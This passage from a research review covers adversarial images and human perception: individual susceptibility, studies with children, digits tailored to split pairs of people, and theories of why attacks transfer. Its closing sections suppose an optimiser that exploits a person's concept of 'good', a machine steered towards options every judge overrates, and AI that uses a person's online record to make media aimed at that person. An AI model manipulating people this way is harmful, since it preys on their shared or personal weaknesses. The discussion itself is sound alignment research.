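Neither Qian and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used adversarial examples, and tests on ordinary pictures may miss the differences that attacks exploit. In the toy world of cats and dogs, a small perturbation fools the texture classifier but not the shape classifier. Yet if the texture number were exactly a tenth of the shape number in every ordinary picture, the two classifiers would have a decision-variable correlation of 1 on those pictures and make the same mistakes.

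## How vulnerability differs between people

Comparisons between networks and people usually average the answers of all the human participants, and very little research has examined how individuals differ. Veerabadran and colleagues, who ran the largest study of whether perturbations sway people, recruited about 100 people for most conditions but did not record their age or sex. All the participants lived in North America, and those in the brief-display experiment came from the researchers' own institute. The researchers say that age and sex may affect susceptibility and leave the question to future studies. Reznik and colleagues recorded the age and sex of their 60 participants but pooled everyone in their analyses.

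People could differ in at least three ways. Some may be easier to sway than others, whatever the picture. A picture that sways one person may have no effect on another. And groups, such as children and adults, may differ on average.

### What an average hides

Suppose four people judge the same four pictures, each perturbed towards a wrong answer. They choose between two answers, so someone unaffected by the perturbation picks the targeted one 50% of the time. The table gives each person's percentage chance of picking the targeted answer in two imaginary groups. In one group only Ana is easily swayed, while in the other each person is easily swayed by just one picture.

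| Person | Ana easily swayed: pictures 1 to 4 | Person's average | One weak spot each: pictures 1 to 4 | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90, 50, 50, 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50, 90, 50, 50 | 60 |
| Cal | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50, 50, 90, 50 | 60 |
| Dee | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 50, 50, 50, 90 | 60 |
| Everyone | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 |

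The pooled averages are identical, both overall and for every picture. Comparing each person's own average is enough to identify Ana, but not to distinguish people who each have one weak spot from people who have a 60% chance on every picture.

That takes repeated testing. Someone with a chance $p$ of picking the targeted answer will answer the same way on two showings of a picture with probability

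$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

In the group with weak spots, a person's two answers to the same picture match 58% of the time on average, while their answers to two different pictures match only 50% of the time. If everyone had a 60% chance on every picture, both figures would be 52%. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it, so the two showings of a picture need to be well separated.

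Weak spots are hard to detect with very small perturbations. If a person's chances typically varied by 5 points from one picture to another, the two rates of agreement would differ by only half a percentage point. An experimenter would have to ask roughly 80,000 questions twice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Veerabadran and colleagues describe no repeated questions. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 pictures for each person, but used the answers to screen out careless participants.

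The published results suggest, though only weakly, that some people are easier to sway overall. In the experiment that alternated between two opposite questions, such as "more cat-like" and "more truck-like", the average lean towards the networks' answer was about 6 points, with a 95% interval of 5 to 7 and therefore a standard error of about half a point. With 389 people, that implies a spread between individuals of about 0.5 × √389, or 10 points. Chance alone, over 96 questions each, would produce a spread of about 5 points, so some people probably did follow the perturbations more than others. Differences in eyesight could explain this, but people also used different screens, and may have differed in how closely they paid attention or in what they took "cat-like" to mean.

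Any weak spots are probably not entirely personal. Veerabadran and colleagues also found pictures that swayed separate groups of participants in the same direction.

### Children and distorted pictures

No published study seems to compare how adversarial examples affect children and adults. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary distortions. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Some saw photographs in which black and white specks replaced up to 35% of the pixels, and others saw photographs with an "eidolon" distortion, which displaces local detail. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and the participant pointed to one of 16 icons to identify the object.

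Young children make more mistakes than adults even on clear pictures. To allow for this, Huber and colleagues divided accuracy at each level of distortion by accuracy without any:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy at this distortion}}{\text{accuracy without distortion}}$$

By this measure, the 4- to 6-year-olds handled the specks about as well as adults did, and the other distortion nearly as well. Their lower raw accuracy came mostly from certain objects. They recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%, but they were nearly as accurate as adults on aeroplanes. Networks trained only on ImageNet were much less robust than even the youngest children, while some networks trained on far larger collections were as robust as the adults or more so.

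The adult baseline is weak because only three adults saw each type of picture. The study also found that children of every age relied on shape, as adults do. When shape and texture conflicted, about 88% to 97% of the answers that matched either one matched the shape.

These results don't show whether a four-year-old is easier or harder to fool than an adult, because random specks aren't aimed at any particular answer. The experiments with robust networks showed that people who cope well with noise can still be misled by designed changes of the same size. The reliance on shape does suggest, however, that attacks on texture would have little effect on children too.

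Perturbations that add misleading outlines might sway young children more than adults. In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, 4- and 5-year-olds searched for parts of objects in two-tone images, which are pictures reduced to black and white patches. Even with a cue, they often chose a plausible outline in the wrong place, such as a hat-like shape that wasn't the hat. However, those images weren't designed to mislead.

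### Digits that divide people

The most direct evidence about individuals comes from pictures designed to make people disagree. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated ambiguous handwritten digits with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. They used gradients from classifiers to steer each step, aiming either for one network to split its probability equally between two digits, such as 3 and 7, or for two networks to give confident, conflicting answers.

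The researchers showed each of 400 people online about 500 of the digits, with no time limit. They discarded the data of 154 people who did badly on ten ordinary digits, which left 246 people and 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures.

A picture counted as a success if at least 80% of the answers went to the two intended digits and each of the two received at least 10%. Success depended heavily on the pair, with rates above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8. The standard was lenient because each picture received only about six answers, so a single dissenter was enough to meet the 10% requirement. A split also doesn't show that people see a picture differently, since six identical people who were all unsure would often split too.

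Better evidence comes from predicting each person's answers. Wei and colleagues first trained networks on everyone's answers to the ambiguous digits, which raised the accuracy of their predictions by about 20 percentage points. They then trained a separate copy for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. This raised accuracy by about another 5 points on average, with improvements for 241 of the 246 people. The gain was largest on the pictures that divided people most. In a smaller test with generated pictures of animals, the gain was about 2 points.

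If people differed only by chance, personal training should not have helped, so at least some of their differences seem to be stable. These may be differences in habit rather than perception. For example, someone who presses "1" whenever in doubt is easier to predict but may see the same thing as everyone else.

The researchers also used each person's network to predict everyone else's answers, and sorted people into eight clusters by how accurate these predictions were. The networks did better within a cluster than outside it, but this is weak evidence for the clusters because the same predictions had defined them. Wei and colleagues suggest that culture or education might separate people, but the analysis doesn't show what the members of a cluster had in common.

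### Steering two people apart

In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to exploit these differences. Eighteen people came to the laboratory in six groups of three, which gave 18 pairs within the groups. Each person first labelled about 500 ambiguous digits, and the researchers trained a separate network on each person's answers to stand in for that person. For every pair, they then generated about 180 new controversial stimuli, digits that one person's network classified as, say, 3 and the other's as 7.

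A picture counted as a success if one person chose one of the two intended digits and the other person chose the other. The success rate was about 3% higher than for the first set of pictures. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit meant for them rose by about 12%. Both gains were statistically reliable.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pair split in this way on 20 of every 100 pictures in the first set. Nobody designed those pictures for that pair, so about 10 of the splits should go in each direction. If the gains are in percentage points, the tailored pictures would produce 23 splits, about 14 of them as intended. Tailoring would therefore influence who gives which answer, but on only about four more pictures in every 100.

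The digits were also ambiguous from the start, so the experiment didn't overturn a confident answer. They had no original version, so there was no perturbation budget to compare with other attacks.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the method to facial expressions. Sixty-six people gave 22,450 answers about the emotions in 1,678 generated faces, or about 13 per face. The paper proposes that people draw the boundaries between expressions in different places, and that networks tuned on their answers could learn those boundaries. As with the digits, disagreement about a face is some evidence for this but does not establish it.

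### Adversarial examples for one brain

In 2015, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested that biological visual systems may have adversarial weaknesses specific to the individual. Reznik and colleagues explain that these could stay hidden because it is hard to target one observer directly. Experimenters don't have access to a person's gradients, so they have to rely on attacks designed on networks, which would tend to miss a weakness that only one person has.

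Evidence from other systems is mixed. In the fly model, perturbations just large enough to fool one trained version usually failed to fool another with identical wiring. But when researchers used a model of one macaque's neurons to alter images of human faces, the images misled classifiers based on two other macaques' neurons about as often as they misled the one based on the first macaque's. Reznik and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether people have weaknesses like those that direct attacks expose in networks.

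Testing the idea would require a good model of one person, which could be built from brain scans. *NeuroVolve* (2025) used models of individual people's brain responses to design pictures that should strongly activate a chosen brain region. Each person's pictures started from the same 1,000 photographs but converged on features that seemed unique to that person.

According to *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026), a model that predicts brain responses can be highly specific to one person and still fail to reflect which pictures that person finds similar. Tuning the models on many people's judgements improved them in general, but only tuning on the person's own judgements recovered individual differences. A model meant to stand in for a particular person should therefore learn from that person's own answers, even if it also uses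 brain scans.

The experiment could then follow the six-day attack on the macaque:

1. Ana and Ben each label thousands of altered photographs, and the experimenters fit a separate copy of the same robust network to each person's answers.
2. They design perturbations of the same photographs, within the same budget, that should change Ana's answer but not Ben's, and others that should do the reverse.
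3. Both people judge both sets, mixed together and repeated on different days, without knowing which set a picture belongs to.
4. The experimenters refit the networks to the new answers and attack again.

Write $s_{AB}$ for how often Ana gives the targeted answer to pictures designed for Ben, and similarly for the other combinations. The personal part of the effect is

$$\frac{(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})}{2}$$

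Suppose Ana gives the targeted answer to 40% of her own pictures and 30% of Ben's, while Ben gives it to 25% of his own and 15% of Ana's. Each scores 10 points higher on their own pictures, so the personal part is 10 points. If Ana were just easier to sway, she might score 40% on both sets and Ben 25% on both, and the personal part would be zero. It would also be zero if one set were just stronger for everyone.

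A reliably positive result would support Kriegeskorte's view, especially if the effect grew as the stand-ins improved. A result near zero would be harder to interpret, because Ana might have no personal weaknesses, or her stand-in might not have been good enough to reveal them. Her eye movements and day-to-day changes in her responses could also spoil a perturbation that depended on very fine detail.

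### Experts, patients and cultures

A limited search found no experiments that used adversarial or network-designed pictures to compare experts with novices, a clinical group with other people, or people from different cultures. The search could have missed some, and there may be studies of radiologists reading altered scans.

Experience probably affects vulnerability. The macaque that practised on altered faces for a month became much harder to fool with new ones, and people who trained on enhanced pictures of moths got better at identifying ordinary moths. But the macaque practised on the attack itself, and the people began as novices. Neither result shows whether years of looking at birds or X-rays make someone harder to fool.

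Comparing existing studies can't show whether vulnerability differs between cultures. Reznik and colleagues accepted only native English speakers living in the United States, and Huber and colleagues recruited children from schools in Bern. Wei and colleagues, who are based mainly in Shenzhen, say that their pictures can't fully capture the influence of culture. The three studies used different pictures and tasks, so any difference in their results could have many causes besides culture.

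Comparing groups properly using perturbations that people overlook would require a large study. Suppose that at a budget of 2 levels, one group leaned towards the targeted answer by 2 points and another by 4. With 24 questions per person, an experimenter would need about 480 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large perturbations from robust networks should require far fewer people, because they change how most people label the picture.

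## What shared vulnerability implies for aligning two recognition systems

Two recognition systems can agree on nearly every ordinary picture and still disagree whenever someone looks for a picture that divides them. Write $f(x)$ and $h(x)$ for the answers that two systems, such as a network and a person, give to picture $x$. There are two ways to measure how much they disagree:

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x)\neq h(x)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_x\big[\text{some } \|\delta\|\le\epsilon \text{ gives } f(x+\delta)\neq h(x+\delta)\big]$$

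We can measure disagreement between two recognition systems in two ways. The first is the chance that they disagree on a picture that wasn't chosen to make them disagree. The second is the chance that an attacker can make them disagree by altering the picture within a set limit. For a standard network and a person, the first can be small while the second is close to 1.

Aligning two systems on a category means keeping their disagreement small, even on inputs chosen to separate them. Both systems can still be easy to fool, since they would agree if the same perturbation changed both answers from "dog" to "crab". Transfer therefore reduces disagreement, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice, because comparing the systems' answers doesn't reveal an error they share. How far two systems can agree depends on what causes each one's mistakes and whether those causes are the same.

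### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the mistakes to patterns that really do help to classify pictures. They call any number computed from a picture a feature. Let $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature $g$ is useful but fragile if it usually points to the right class and an attacker can reverse it:

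$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

In the toy world of the first section, cats had shape +1 and texture +0.1, and dogs had the opposite values. Ilyas and colleagues rescale features to have the same spread, so shape and texture both score 1 on ordinary pictures. An attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers the shape score to 0.8 but the texture score to −1. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't penalize a network for relying on texture.

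To test whether real photographs contain such features, they altered each training picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a new label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
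|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing because its labels follow a fixed rule. If that rule labelled every dog a "cat", a network that learned from the visible animal would also call dogs cats in the ordinary test pictures, and would be wrong. The networks must have learned from the perturbations, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs.

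Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a "human" phenomenon, because people chose the standard of similarity that makes some of a network's features count as fragile. A network has no reason to prefer ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that these patterns may be useful only to one kind of training. They repeated the test with three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network trained with labels reached 64.5% as much accuracy with fragile features as with complete pictures. For a method that learns to match altered copies of the same picture, the figure was 7.4%. Sturdy features, also extracted from a network trained with labels, gave 88.0% and 77.5% respectively.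 Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between the methods.

People don't learn to see by sorting photographs into a fixed list of classes. If fragile features are mostly shortcuts for that task, people should respond to them only weakly, as they did in the experiments with standard networks.

### Signal, noise and artifact

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects the fragile features to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had served their ancestors well. A network has no such ancestry, so it may generalise successfully from properties that people would never consider.

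Buckner argues that a feature can be useful for prediction without being a real property of the object. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light is, but there is no flare in the scene. Buckner calls such a feature an artifact, a product of how the system processes its input. But many animals see real colour differences that people can't, so people's inability to see a feature doesn't show that it is an artifact.

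So when a person and a network disagree about an altered picture, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. Buckner adds that for artificially generated pictures, there is often no correct answer. One remedy the paper suggests is to analyse the same data with many different methods and trust the features that keep appearing. Li and colleagues later did something close to this, and the fragile features mostly didn't keep appearing. That makes them look more like artifacts, although three additional methods are a small sample.

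### Mistakes in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial examples without appealing to special features. Networks misclassify some pictures when random noise is added, and this alone implies that they also misclassify versions much closer to the original.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, whose boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose the boundary is at distance $d$ from a picture, and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds $d$. If $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

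$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With noise of 0.1 per value and an error rate of 1%, $d$ is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise as a whole is far longer. On a picture with 150,528 values, its typical L2 norm is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n} = 0.1 \times 388 \approx 39$$

A classifier that withstands 99% of random changes with a norm of 39 therefore fails under a designed change with a norm of 0.23, about 170 times smaller. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a norm of only 5.5, so the ratio is about 24. An ordinary boundary produces both ratios, because a picture with many values has many directions in which noise can miss the boundary.

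Real networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that the networks' mistakes lie at roughly the distances this formula predicts. In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such mistake would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

A theorem extends part of this to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. At least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of a mistake, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and $\mu$ is the error rate on the noisy copies. Arguments of this kind led Veerabadran and colleagues to accept that people must have adversarial examples too. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, noise with a norm of 30 raised people's error rate by 1.8 percentage points. If such noise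 made a person misname 1.8% of the noisy copies of one photograph, half of the copies would lie within a distance of only 0.16 of a picture that the person gets wrong.

That is far below any perturbation known to change people's answers. But the theorem assumes that the same pixel values always produce the same answer, and people are less consistent. Some of the extra errors probably came from lapses or chance variation in the brain. A perturbation of 0.16 spread over the whole picture would also change each pixel value by about a tenth of a level, which an ordinary screen can't show.

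### What each theory predicts about transfer

If fragile features come from the data, two networks trained on similar photographs should learn many of the same ones, and an attack on one should often fool the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on pictures they had altered using a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those pictures. But the theory doesn't cover every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who designed perturbations that did not transfer and from which a new network could learn nothing useful.

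Ford and colleagues' account instead implies matched sensitivity. Two linear classifiers with the same error rate in noise have boundaries at the same distance from the picture, but the boundaries can face in any direction. If the directions are unrelated, a step towards one boundary typically moves the picture only 1/388 as far towards or away from the other. Error in noise can therefore explain why two systems are equally fragile, but something else must align their boundaries for adversarial inputs to transfer.

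*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) attributed transfer to networks behaving too much like linear classifiers. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed mechanism. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. An attacker can then add a little evidence for several unrelated classes, which adds up to evidence for the target class.

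Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could control how much the classes overlapped. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When classes had to share dimensions, how often attacks transferred between networks depended on the training data. If the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. If the inputs occurred together in pairs, 33% did. When a single pattern governed which inputs tended to occur together, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way and 98% transferred. They also found signs of this mechanism in image classifiers, but describe it as one sufficient cause among several.

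This suggests that people and networks share weaknesses to the extent that the same regularities shaped both. People also learn from movement and touch, so the overlap should be partial. No one has tested whether concepts in the brain interfere with one another in this way.

The theory of fragile features also fits the finding that attacks on people work better when they are designed on robust networks, which rely on sturdier features. In a study of 36 models, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks designed on adversarially trained networks also transferred better between machines. At least some of the target networks were adversarially trained too, which probably favoured those attacks.

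### From a macaque's neurons to the concept of "good"

In online discussion of Guo and colleagues' macaque study, readers have extended its result from vision to values. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neurons in a macaque's IT cortex are about as easy to disturb as units in an adversarially trained network.
2. A primate's visual concepts, such as "dog", are therefore about as robust as the network's.
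3. The human cortex has much the same structure in the areas for vision, language and abstract thought, so a person's concept of "good" is about as robust as their concept of "dog".
4. A machine could therefore hold a concept of "good" at least as robustly as a person does.
5. A powerful optimiser could still exploit either one. It could arrange a person's surroundings to seem extremely virtuous to that person and to nobody else.

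Unstable neurons are weak evidence of unstable perception because, as Lonnqvist and colleagues objected, stable perception may rest on many unstable neurons. But the argument doesn't need evidence from neurons. Disrupting people's perception took only about twice the perturbation that disrupted a robust network, which directly supports a rough parity in perception.

The inference from recognising dogs to recognising what is good is much weaker. Systems with similar structure aren't necessarily similarly robust. A standard ResNet-50 and a robust one have the same architecture, but they are trained differently, and the standard one's units are more than ten times as sensitive. People get constant practice at recognising objects and quick feedback when they are wrong. Feedback on moral judgements is slower and more disputed, though people can also check moral judgements by reasoning and argument.

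It is unclear what equal robustness would mean for an abstract concept. A perturbation budget for pictures limits how much pixel values can change. Adding "not" to a description of an action is a tiny change to the text, but it should reverse the verdict on whether the action is good. Without an agreed measure of how much a situation has changed, nobody can compare the robustness of the concept "good" with that of "dog".

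The argument also treats a glance as a considered judgement. The macaque saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their pictures fooled only people who saw them briefly, although Veerabadran and colleagues later found that perturbations had small effects on people with no time limit. Besides looking for longer, someone deciding whether an action is good can gather more facts, wait to see what happens or ask someone else. But an optimiser can use the extra time too, especially if it observes the person's reactions and adjusts what it shows them.

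Finally, two systems can be equally robust and still make different errors. If a person and a machine each misjudge 30% of a set of designed cases with two possible answers, they could disagree on anywhere from none to 60% of the cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. Some robust networks, for example, disagreed with people about generated pictures. A machine whose concept of "good" is as robust as a person's could therefore still pursue things that people consider bad.

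The warning about optimisers holds up best against these objections. A machine that copied a person's concept perfectly would copy its weaknesses too, and a search for whatever scores highest tends to find them. In two small examples, altered dog pictures drove a macaque's neurons harder than the objects that normally excite them most, and gull chicks prefer a striped rod to a beak. Neither example shows that people's moral judgement has comparable weaknesses.

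### A panel of judges

The same discussion raised the possibility of optimising for the median reaction of 100 people, in the hope that individual weaknesses would average out. To see what this would do, write person $i$'s rating of option $x$ as

$$r_i(x) = v(x) + c(x) + e_i(x)$$

where $v$ is the option's real value, $c$ is an error that everyone shares and $e_i$ is an error peculiar to that person. Suppose all three vary independently between options along normal curves, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3. A machine then picks the highest-rated of a million options. The winning rating is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and on average it breaks down like this:

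| Machine optimises for | Real value of the chosen option | Shared error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| The average rating of 100 people | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

The median gives nearly the same figures as the average. Averaging is worth doing because it more than doubles the real value of the chosen option and almost eliminates individual errors. But it also more than doubles the shared error, because it in effect steers the machine towards options that everybody overrates. A newcomer asked to check the choice would overrate it by 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for an option picked to please one person.

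In this example, real value and shared error grow together. If shared errors can be more extreme than real differences in value, a more intensive search will find more and more error.

Experiments with pictures show the same tendency. Attacks designed on several networks at once fool unseen networks more often, which is why Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten together. They also perturbed one cat photograph using between one and ten networks, and the cat looked markedly less like a dog when they used fewer. This informal illustration fits the idea that a bigger panel pushes an attacker towards features that people share. Replacing the people with robust networks, as the discussion also suggested, might not help much, because attacks on robust networks seem to transfer especially well.

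Recognition systems that differ more should share fewer errors. Li and colleagues' results suggest combining networks that learned by different methods, since attacks hardly transferred between them. An attacker with access to all the networks can still attack them together, but may have to change the picture more. At some point, the easiest way to make every system classify a picture as a dog may be to draw a convincing dog.

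Agreement among judges is reassuring when only the picture matters, but less so when they use the picture to learn about something else. Any number of judges could agree that a photograph shows a clean kitchen without knowing what was outside the frame.

### Robust recognisers or systems that tolerate mistakes

Before running their experiment, Elsayed and colleagues described what each possible result would imply. If people resist a class of attacks, their brains show that a robust recogniser is possible, and engineers can look for the mechanism. If people are fooled too, researchers should perhaps focus less on making each model robust and more on designing systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are vulnerable.

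People ignore most of the perturbations that fool a standard network, which shows that much more robust recognisers are possible, and adversarial training has already produced some. But people are also fooled by larger perturbations designed on robust networks, so the human brain isn't an example of a recogniser that can't be fooled.

Ford and colleagues' theorem shows how demanding complete robustness would be. Suppose engineers wanted at least half of the noisy copies of a picture, with noise of 0.1 per value, to be an L2 distance of more than 3 from any mistake. That is a modest distance, and the noise itself is 13 times as large. The error rate on noisy copies would still have to be below $\Phi(-30)$, or about one in $10^{197}$, which is too low for any test to confirm. The figure applies to noisy copies, and a classifier might do better on clean pictures, but it suggests that gradually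 reducing ordinary errors won't eliminate adversarial ones.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that networks are vulnerable because they accept too wide a range of images as members of each class. The researchers started from random noise and changed it until a network confidently assigned it to a class. For ImageNet networks, the accepted images varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while photographs of one class varied in about 20. With so wide a range accepted, almost every photograph is close to an image that the network would assign to the wrong class, so an attacker needs to make only a small change. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range were more robust, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than the photographs cover.

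The comparison is uneven because the 20 directions describe photographs that people took, and nobody searched from noise for every image that a person would accept. Gaziv and colleagues did start from noise in one test, and people chose the target category 70% of the time. They had to choose one of nine categories, so they may not have been confident, but the set of images that people accept is probably larger than the set of photographs.

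The researchers call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. They warn that making an AI system behave as people intend on all possible pictures and text may be even harder than making classifiers robust, which a decade of work has not achieved. As a remedy, they propose a robust recogniser whose concepts are as narrow as people's.

In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worries more about the people, fearing that AI will use a record of one person's online behaviour to generate video, sound and text aimed at that person's brain. Sohl-Dickstein sees the transfer experiments as a hint that controlling people this way is possible. But a 2-point lean between two nearly identical pictures is very far from addiction or outrage, and the attempt to tailor digits to individuals changed few answers. That attempt, however, used a few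 hundred answers from each person, while an online service may have years of data.

Better recognition in machines wouldn't address that danger, because the person makes the mistake. A system designed to tolerate mistakes might limit how long a machine can adjust its output to one person's reactions, or have someone who hasn't seen that output check important decisions. That check works only if the second person doesn't share the weakness, and experiments have so far measured shared weaknesses much better than individual ones.
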